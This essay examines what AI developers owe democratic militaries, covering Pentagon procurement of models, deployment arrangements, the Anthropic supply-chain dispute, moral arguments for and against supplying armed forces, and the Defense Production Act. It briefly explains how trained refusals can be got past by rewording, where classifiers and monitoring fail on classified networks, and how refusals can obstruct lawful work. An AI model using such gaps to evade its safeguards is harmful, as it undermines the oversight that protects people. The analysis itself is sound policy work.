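# What AI developers owe to national security and military customers in democracies

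## What do armed forces buy from AI developers, and on what terms?

General-purpose AI is software, most often a large language model such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that people can use for many tasks its makers never specified. The companies that train these models, known as developers, first sold them to the public and to businesses. They now also supply the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democratic states, above all those of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The two sides disagree about what they owe each other. A government may think that a company which prospers under its protection ought to help defend it on the government's terms, while the company may think it has a right to rule out some uses of its product. In 2026 a contract dispute of this kind reached the courts, between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the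 Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

### A product without a fixed use

An anti-ship missile is built for a specific purpose, so its buyer can write down what range and accuracy it must have, test for them and train crews on the results. Ordinary software also has a set purpose. A payroll program, for example, calculates pay by rules that one programmer wrote and another can read. A single language model, by contrast, can summarise a travel regulation, write computer code or rank a list of buildings by military importance, depending on the instruction, and its answers can be wrong even when they sound confident. Its developer trains it on a huge body of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers. This produces a file of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules.

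This makes the product hard to test in advance, since nobody can list everything users will ask of it. The developer also has less idea than a missile maker of how its customer will use the product. A model sold to a defence ministry may serve as a typing aid or as a component of an air campaign, and possibly as both under one contract.

### What agencies use it for

Office work probably accounts for the most users of the AI that armed forces buy. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to its three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would follow, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three handle sensitive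 but unclassified material there, including planning papers, policy drafts, logistics and travel forms. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million had tried the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

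Those counts of use are weak evidence of usefulness. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's claim that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on GenAI.mil, although the department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The department is probably counting some quite simple tools as agents.

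Intelligence agencies collect more text and imagery than their analysts can review, and a model can translate, search and summarise it. The newsletter writer Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. He also reports a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for operations in computer networks. Military planners want models too, and one Pentagon project, Agent Network, is to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

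Support to targeting is the most contested use. US forces get it mainly through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and operational data for commanders. The system has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Many of them do no targeting work, since its functions include logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). But US Central Command reportedly used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran in 2026. With targeting support, a person still decides on each attack, though perhaps quickly and from a list that a model drew up, whereas a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making that decision.

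Planning and targeting are also the uses in which a model could contribute most directly to escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the step from crisis to war. Escalation can happen without anyone intending it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 pilot on an air-sampling flight towards the North Pole got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect him, though neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered any of this.

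### From developer to user

A model can reach a soldier or analyst directly from its developer or through one or two other companies. The Pentagon publishes few of its contract terms, so outsiders know more about the usual technical arrangements than about any particular contract.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own servers and the agency sends requests to it. The developer can see prompts and answers as far as the privacy terms allow, block requests as they arrive, and switch to a new version of the model overnight. The agency can see only the prompts and answers.

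Armed forces often get a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, which runs it in data centres that meet government security rules. The customer usually controls the logs, and the developer sees little of the traffic unless the contract gives it access. The developer still makes every new version but may no longer decide when the customer switches to one.

In Maven, an integrator, Palantir, adds a layer between the model and the user. Its software determines which data go to the model, supplies part of the instructions and presents the answer, so the user may hardly notice whose model it is. Palantir cannot retrain another company's closed model, but it can switch to a different one. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Maven moved from Claude to other models, including ChatGPT and Grok. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for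 research and engineering, told reporters that Maven's switch had been complete for months.

A model sold to the military may run on a classified network. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level", with level 5 for sensitive unclassified data and levels 6 and 7 for classified data. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so cleared staff have to bring in each new version of a model, and the developer usually cannot see how it is used. When a reporter asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A developer can see some of this use by sending its own staff in with the model, and OpenAI's contract now provides for company engineers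 to work inside military commands.

Open-weight models are different because their developers, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA, publish the weights, so a customer who has them can retrain the model without asking anyone.

### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer that wants to rule out some use of its model can put the limit in the model's training, in the systems around the model, or in the contract.

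Training can teach a model to decline certain requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. Such limits are built into the weights, so they apply on any network, even when nobody from the company is monitoring the model's use. But they are crude, because the model cannot check who is asking or why. Rewording a request may get past them, and a refusal that suits the general public may obstruct an analyst doing lawful work. Developers therefore make special versions for government, and how far those should go is contentious. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept published a contract document that described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it was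 a draft and that the company rejected the phrase.

A developer can run classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests to the model and its answers, and monitor patterns of use. Together with the model's trained refusals, these make up the safety stack. Classifiers are quicker to change than the model itself, and monitoring can catch misuse that no single request would reveal. But on a classified network, the developer can run classifiers only if the government lets it install them, and its staff can review use only if they have clearances and permission.

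The contract limit is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a developer's model. A policy can draw distinctions that software handles badly, such as between watching a foreign army and watching one's own citizens. But it cannot block a prohibited use. It works if the customer complies, or if the developer learns of a breach and is willing to act against a customer that can classify the evidence.

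The "all lawful uses" clause, which US documents also call "any lawful use", removes the developer's own list of forbidden uses from the contract and lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. The clause alone does not change trained refusals or classifiers, so a military customer could obtain it and still have a model that declines its requests. Wording about refusal rates would therefore matter even in a contract that already allowed every lawful use.

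### How the terms changed

Developers' limits on military work go back to a staff protest at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven Smart System, in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and Google took part of the work. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or other technology intended mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that broke international norms. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

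The pledge lasted until February 2025. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in an announcement by CDAO (2025), awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. (The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.)

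The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The contracts cover much more than a software licence. The companies were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". They could receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, talk through simulated crises in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that having the companies forecast these risks is a conflict of interest, because they would be judging the dangers of their own products. The objection has force where the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone, but the developers know things about unreleased models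 that an outside assessor would have to learn from them.

It was still unsettled who could forbid which uses of AI when Pete Hegseth, the secretary, set out the Pentagon's position in a strategy memo on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memo requires "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. It also bars models with ideological "tuning", makes "objectivity" a criterion for purchases, and requires new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It justifies this approach by describing military AI as a race in which the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people want it to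 do).

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law prohibits little. No US statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons, and the department buys commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data. The Pentagon answers that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. The same idea has spread to civilian agencies, where a draft clause described by the law firm Thompson Hine would give the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of a contract, to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The contractor would also be responsible for compliance by any outside company whose model it used, so the terms would affect developers that had signed no agreement with the government.

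### Who supplies the Pentagon now

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, named eight suppliers for its classified networks, all for "lawful operational use". Four train their own models, namely Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are on the list mainly as cloud providers. The eighth, the start-up Reflection, had not released a model when Warren wrote in July.

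Anthropic is missing because it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. By September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington later backed the company's removal, as Law360 reports in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Michael has said that depending on one model was a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any developer can fall behind.

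The department has not published the eight agreements. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. The records that The Intercept obtained show only a small part of the terms. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks has a section headed "System Oversight", whose text the government blacked out entirely. The records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network agreements.

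## Do AI companies owe democratic governments help with their security?

Eight companies accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its two bans and lost the work. Whether it wronged anyone by refusing depends partly on whether developers owe democratic governments their help. Some executives and writers claim that developers have a duty to contribute, a moral duty to help a democratic government defend itself whether or not the law requires it.

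### Four duties under one name

"Help" could mean supplying models to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It could also mean warning the government of dangers, such as a new model's ability to find flaws in the software that runs power stations. A developer might have a duty to protect its own models from theft, since a foreign agency that copies the weights gets the whole product. It might also have a duty not to obstruct the government's defence work.

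Obstruction here means deceiving officials about what a model can do, secretly making a delivered model fail, or cutting off service without notice in the middle of an operation. It does not include declining to sell or publicly criticising a war. The definition has to be narrow because, if turning down a contract counted, the duty not to obstruct would amount to a duty to supply.

A company can keep one of these duties while breaking another. Suppose a developer run by pacifists sells nothing to any army, but guards its weights closely and reports every dangerous ability it finds. A competitor that sells the Pentagon everything it makes but keeps its weights on a badly secured server may well do the country more harm.

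On one view, companies have no such duties. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970) that executives who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect taxing people who never elected them. His argument would rule out both patriotic discounts and costly refusals to sell. But Friedman also expected companies to respect "ethical custom" as well as the law, and custom forbids exposing other people to serious danger without telling them. Even on his view, then, a duty to warn of serious dangers is easier to defend than a duty to supply the government.

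### The debt to the state

The best-known argument for supplying the armed forces comes from two executives of Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. Karp and Zamiska (2025), in *The Technological Republic*, reason roughly as follows:

1. The American state, and its armed forces in particular, made Silicon Valley's rise possible.
2. People who prosper through such support owe something in return.
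3. What they owe includes taking part in the nation's defence.
4. So the Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in it.

Palantir's 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), calls this obligation a "moral debt". The company earns much of its revenue from defence work, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

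The history is mostly sound. Federal money paid for research on rockets, satellites and the precursors of AI from the 1940s. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division started in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites from the late 1950s, and for a time after the Second World War all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. But the government was a paying customer of Fairchild and the missile makers, and buying from a company does not normally entitle a customer to its loyalty, let alone to the loyalty of companies that other people founded nearby half a century later.

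A stronger argument that developers owe governments a debt would rest on benefits for which governments don't bill them, such as basic research, working courts and protection from invasion. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished benefits people accept from those they merely receive, and held that only accepted benefits create obligations of fairness. A developer receives protection from invasion whether it wants it or not. But it also chooses where to incorporate, hires from universities partly funded by federal grants and lobbies for favourable rules, so it is probably closer to accepting the benefits than an ordinary citizen is.

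Even if the debt is real, it doesn't clearly oblige a company to build military software. Pedersen, in *A Republic, If You Can Build It*, rewrites Karp's list so that the same debt obliges engineers to repair the country, including its sidewalks, and the planet. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* describes a tacit bargain in which America left Silicon Valley's eccentrics alone and received a remarkable set of technologies. If that was the bargain, Silicon Valley has already kept its side. Developers also owe something to people in other countries. Their models learn mostly from the public internet, as Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, and people all over the world wrote it.

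A reviewer in *Book Notes* reads Karp and Zamiska as holding that the American nation should demand loyalty from those who prosper most. But they also credit Silicon Valley's rise to the West's protection of individual rights against the state, and a debt to that tradition could hardly oblige a company to help a government violate those rights. The debt may oblige a rich company to do its fair share for the country, but it doesn't entitle the government to a particular product on the government's terms.

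### Keeping democracies ahead of autocracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues from what may happen next. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and build better AI sooner. It would then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, applied this reasoning to his own company's military sales:

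1. Very capable AI will give great military and political power to whoever leads in it.
2. Autocracies could use that power to conquer other countries and to make repression at home almost impossible to end.
3. Democracies can resist only if they have comparable AI.
4. So it makes sense for developers to arm democracies with AI, "carefully and within limits".

The limits matter to Amodei's argument because he thinks armed democracies can turn on their own people, as an immune system can attack its own body. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy only with great caution, mainly because a few people might then control a drone army without needing anyone else to obey.

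Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further than Amodei and calls this a duty. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that America's AI developers "have a duty to work with" its armed forces and intelligence agencies. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that China could close the gap by building power stations faster than America and stealing the algorithms.

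The Gulf War is less simple than he suggests. Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that the coalition's technology did so much damage because Iraqi units were also badly trained and made mistakes that left them exposed to it. Better models may likewise achieve little for forces that do not know how to use them. This gives developers some reason to work closely with armed forces, but it also means that a lead in AI research will not produce a military advantage by itself.

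Aschenbrenner's premises support the duty to prevent theft better than the duty to supply. If China can copy an American model's weights, the American lead disappears, however many contracts the developer has signed. He says the most urgent task is to lock down the labs. He also wants a lead for the sake of safety, because democracies that were two years ahead could spend six months checking a dangerous system, but would not dare to if they were only two months ahead. A developer does much more to preserve that lead by guarding its weights than by selling a model to a logistics command.

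It is unclear how long any such lead would last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Abiri uses this to argue against scrapping safety rules, but it also weakens the idea that one company's help could secure a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner would reply that once AI starts to improve itself, even a few months' lead could be decisive. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The case for a duty to supply depends heavily on the political forecasts, including what governments would do with a lead.

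Other people start from some of the same premises and reach the opposite conclusion. If military demand speeds up a race, racing leads developers to neglect safety, and nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, then supplying the military makes a shared disaster more likely. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, concludes that machines would be the only winners of a race between America and China. Aschenbrenner answers that a treaty would not hold, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Whoever is right, Tegmark's objection applies mainly to building more capable systems. A contract that pays for a new frontier model could add to the race, while a licence to sort maintenance records with an existing model adds very little.

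### Creating a danger, and knowing about it

AI developers profit from selling models that give people the ability to do serious harm. If those who profit by exposing others to a danger should reduce it and disclose it, then developers should do both for the dangers their models create. This argument does not oblige them to supply the military. Similarly, a factory that makes explosives has to lock its store and tell the fire brigade what is inside, but it does not have to give explosives to the army.

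The facts for this argument come from Amodei's essays. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might double or triple a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. The company then added classifiers that block answers that could help with this, and on some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running them. Other protections were poor. In one MIT study, 36 of 38 DNA synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

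In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei wants the law to require developers to protect their weights, report safety incidents promptly and submit to outside tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also says he has a duty to be open about the risks. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to hold back competitors. That accusation is a good reason to have outsiders test the claims, as he proposes, but developers should still be free to warn people, because a self-interested warning can be correct.

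By this argument, a developer whose model finds security flaws should probably help the people who must fix them, including government agencies, and that may mean giving them the model early. But the argument only covers help with the danger that the developer created, so a model's usefulness to hackers doesn't oblige its developer to assist with a bombing campaign.

A related argument bases the duty to help on ability instead of responsibility. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, held that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything comparably important ought to do so. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) reports a version of this idea in Karp and Zamiska's book, which urges technology companies to use their exceptional money and power in the national interest. The argument is strong when a democracy faces attack and only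 one developer can prevent disaster, but it weakens as more companies become able to help.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three people connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains what developers can offer that governments lack. In its example, half a dozen mathematicians looking for a way to break codes could pursue one promising long shot at a cost of perhaps a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. No theory predicts what such a search would find, so a government that wants to know what an enemy might discover has to run the search itself, on the best models.

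They found that the government could make little use of those models for its most important defence needs, but they blamed this mainly on a lack of computing infrastructure and on slow policy and procurement. They wrote in November 2025, before most of the classified-network agreements, so the situation has probably improved. Bowne (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, after surveying and interviewing business decision-makers at AI firms, who saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting methods. Simpler contracts would therefore probably do more than moral argument to persuade most companies to work with the government.

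The argument from ability is strongest for warnings. Several companies can sell a capable model, but often only the developer knows what its unreleased model can do. Telling the government usually burdens the developer far less than a surprise could harm the government.

### Complicity in wrongful killing

The most serious objection to supplying armed forces is that they kill people, and sometimes wrongly. Someone who knowingly contributes to a wrongful killing shares responsibility for it. A developer whose model helps choose targets contributes to the killings that follow. If the developer knows or should know that some of those killings will be wrongful, it shares responsibility for those.

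An objection this broad would also condemn steelmakers and taxpayers. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contributor adds to it, what the contributor knows or should know, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A model that fills in travel forms adds almost nothing to a particular air strike, while one that ranks buildings for bombing adds a lot. Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, similarly considered which civilian workers an army may attack by distinguishing those who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers need to live. A company selling general-purpose AI can provide both kinds of support under one contract.

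AI companies have particular difficulty knowing how their tools are used on classified networks. Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Ignorance usually reduces blame, but less so for a company that agreed in advance to a deployment it could not monitor. Such a company needs another way to learn of serious misuse, or a good reason to trust the people who can see how its tools are used.

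An AI developer is further removed from a government's use of its model when another company integrates the model into its own product. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) distinguish a company that contributes to harm from one whose products are linked to it through a business partner, and expect both to look into the matter. The Decoder reports that some of Anthropic's critics point to its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants. The partnership shows a business relationship, but whether Anthropic contributed to the tracking depends on whether Claude was used for any of it, which the partnership alone does not establish.

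Philosophers also disagree about whether it is enough for a supplier's customer to fight by the rules. On Walzer's traditional view, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight and should be judged by their conduct. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan replied that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they attack only enemy soldiers. If McMahan is right, a supplier has to consider whether a war's cause is just as well as how the army picks its targets. A supplier also has fewer excuses than a conscript, since nobody threatens it with prison for declining a sale and it has lawyers and time to think. But the four developers that signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 could not judge the bombing of Iran when they signed, because it came the following year. A company that signs a contract before a war starts needs a way to withdraw if it later finds the war unjust.

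The complicity argument therefore gives a company reason to set conditions on what it supplies, and to refuse if it cannot get them. It doesn't justify refusing all military work, because armed forces also stop invasions and shoot down missiles, and helping them do that is not helping with a wrong.

### Employees, foreign users and lawless governments

Google's staff protested in 2018 partly because they had not joined the company to help with drone warfare. They argued that people should not have to take part in killing they think is wrong, and that a company makes them take part when it puts their work to military use without asking them.

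The usual reply is that objectors can change teams or leave. At a missile maker that is fair enough, since everyone knows what the factory makes. It works less well for general-purpose AI, because an engineer who improves a model's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the ones choosing targets. A developer can at least tell applicants about its military work and let staff stay off projects for military customers. But employees disagree among themselves, and some would be ashamed to work for a company that refused to help its own country. Conscience gives each of them a claim not to do the work personally. It does not give the objectors a veto over everyone else. (Bowne's survey cannot show how common such objections are, because it covered business decision-makers.)

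Foreign users have a different complaint. They trust developers with private questions and company secrets, and a developer that helps its home government spy on them turns a product they paid for against them. Governments may put their own citizens first, and a company can reasonably give its home country some priority too, but that would not excuse handing over customers' conversations without legal process or secretly altering the version of a model that foreigners use.

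The limits American developers propose mostly protect Americans. Anthropic's disputed ban covers mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei wants to prohibit the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but keep them available against foreign adversaries. Yet his case for helping democracies rests on the freedom of people everywhere, and he writes that some large-scale AI surveillance should count as a crime against humanity. By that reasoning, Brazilians and Germans also have some claim to protection.

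Some elected governments break the law. A critic in Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and pointed to an American president who had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. If the duty to help depends on a government being democratic and lawful, it presumably weakens when the government stops behaving that way.

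This objection seriously weakens the argument from debt, since a debtor usually has to pay even an unpleasant creditor. It weakens the argument from justice less. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) held that people have a natural duty to support just institutions. Such a duty is to support courts, elections and the defence of the population, and only indirectly whoever holds office, so it gives a company no reason to help an official who is defying a court.

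No government obeys the law all the time, so a single illegal act cannot cancel all of a company's obligations to it. A more workable test is whether courts and the legislature can still discover unlawful uses and stop them. Amodei worries that AI makes this harder, because officials would need fewer people to carry out an order, so fewer people could refuse. A company should not make itself the final judge of foreign policy either. Econlib asks what role Karp and Zamiska's partnership between engineers and political leaders would leave for the rest of the population, and one could ask the same if engineers alone decided which wars a country may fight.

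### "If we refuse, someone worse will supply it"

Executives often answer objections by saying that refusing a contract is pointless because a less careful competitor will take it. Whether that is true depends on how likely a competitor is to take the contract, how soon it would do so, and how well it would do the job.

Suppose a military campaign will last 24 months, and using a developer's model in it will cause 10 additional wrongful deaths a month. If the developer supplies the model, there will be 240 additional wrongful deaths. If it refuses, the expected number is the probability that a rival steps in, times the number of months the rival supplies its model, times the additional wrongful deaths per month with that model. The figures below are invented.

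| Rival | Chance it steps in | Delay | Wrongful deaths a month | Expected total | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready and similar | 90% | 4 months | 10 | 180 | 60 fewer deaths |
| Ready but careless | 90% | 4 months | 15 | 270 | 30 more deaths |
| Slow and less capable | 50% | 12 months | 8 | 48 | 192 fewer deaths |

Refusal can be worthwhile even if a rival will probably replace the developer. With a 90% chance of replacement after four months, refusal still prevents a quarter of the deaths. It would increase deaths only if the rival's model caused more than 13 a month, about a third more than the developer's own. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a much weaker argument against refusing than "someone worse will do it", and an executive who makes the second argument should be able to say how much worse the rival would be.

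This calculation leaves out the lives that the model may save. If it helps intercept missiles and saves 20 people a month, it saves 480 over the campaign. If the developer refuses and a similar rival is ready, 360 people are saved instead of 480, so refusal prevents 60 wrongful deaths but means 120 fewer people are saved. If the rival is slow and 80% as good at interception, refusal prevents 192 wrongful deaths, but 384 fewer people are saved. A developer does better if it can sell the model for interception and keep it out of target selection, which is one reason limits on use matter so much to both sides.

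Events in 2026 give some idea of how easily a government can replace an AI supplier. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that xAI quickly agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, despite concerns within the government about its security. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models within about seven months of declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the same article had predicted that the administration would almost certainly have to give up because Claude was so deeply embedded. So replacement was near certain, but it took months. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how good the replacements were.

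Grogan adds that a government with an open-weight model has a substitute that no vendor can withdraw. His claim that such models now match the best closed ones is too strong, since they still trail by some months. That gap may hardly matter for translation or logistics.

If a rival can replace a developer quickly and well, the government does not much need that developer, and the case for a duty based on rare ability largely disappears. An executive who tells staff that refusing would change nothing therefore cannot consistently tell the public that the country's safety depends on the company's help.

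The fact that someone else would do the work doesn't make it right to take part either. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but could take a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will do the work. Williams thought that a theory that only compares the two outcomes leaves out the fact that George would be the one doing it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), likewise holds people accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally participate, even when their own part made no difference. A getaway driver is still accountable if another driver would have taken his place. The number of deaths still matters, and if a rival would kill far more people, a developer might be justified in staying to prevent that. It would then have to use its position to reduce the harm,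 and leave if it could not.

If each developer decides to sign because it expects the others to, they will all sign, even if each would have preferred a common limit. Amodei describes a similar problem with safety classifiers, which each company can save money by removing. One developer's refusal may encourage others to hold out for better terms, or the consequences may deter them.

### Which duties survive

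The objections barely weaken the duty to protect models from theft. Guarding weights does not help anyone to kill, protects foreign users as well as citizens, and makes sense whoever is in office. How much security a company owes depends on what a thief could do with the model. For a developer that publishes its weights, the same reasons apply to the decision whether to publish.

A developer also has a duty to warn others when it has good evidence of a serious danger and they could do something about it. It should normally tell the government first. If officials are likely to ignore the warning or use it to seek dangerous capabilities for themselves, the developer may have to warn the legislature, outside testers or the public, without publishing instructions for causing the harm.

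AI companies still have a narrow duty not to obstruct. A company must be honest about what its model can do and give a customer time to replace the model before ending service. It may still refuse new work, argue in public and go to court. If a government were using the model against its own population, the company could cut off service at once.

An AI company has a duty to supply models to a democratic government only if the population faces a grave threat, the government can't get comparable help elsewhere in time, and the help will go to a just and lawful defence. The company must also have a realistic way to learn of serious abuse and stop contributing to it, and must be able to bear the burden of helping. A developer with the only effective defence against a cyberattack on Taiwan's hospitals would probably meet these conditions. One of several companies bidding to put a chatbot on American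 military desktops does not, so it may accept or decline the contract.

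## Can the US government force an AI company to serve it?

A company with no moral duty to sell to the Pentagon might still have a legal one. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened both to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the product as a danger to national security and the second treats it as indispensable.

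### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. When Joe Biden ordered AI developers in 2023 to report on training, safety tests and model weights, he used only the act's Title VII, which lets the government collect information. That order has since been rescinded. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel a company to do work.

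Under Title I, an agency can give its order a priority rating, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of other customers' orders. If a developer's servers were full, for example, it would have to serve the Pentagon first. The government does this regularly, including for software, and neither side in the Anthropic dispute questioned this use of Title I.

The title also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise rarely used them, and courts have hardly tested them.

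Title I sets a low threshold, requiring the president to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists a further condition, that the president must find the material scarce, critical and impossible to obtain otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. But the statute attaches that condition to controls on a material's general distribution, so it may not protect a single developer from an order about its contract. Because wilful disobedience is a crime, Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can come within days.

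### New terms or a new model?

Suppose the government demands Claude without Anthropic's usage policy but doesn't ask for changes to the model. It can argue that it wants an existing product on different terms, since the weights are the same. The words "upon such conditions" seem to allow that. Anthropic can reply that the policy's limits are part of the service and that nobody can buy Claude without them, so the government is demanding a new product.

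The difference matters because the act does not clearly cover products that a company doesn't already make. Some agencies think it covers them. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks Congress would have had to say plainly that it does. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker. Unless the department directs otherwise, they let a company reject a priority order if it is for "an item not supplied" or if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale.

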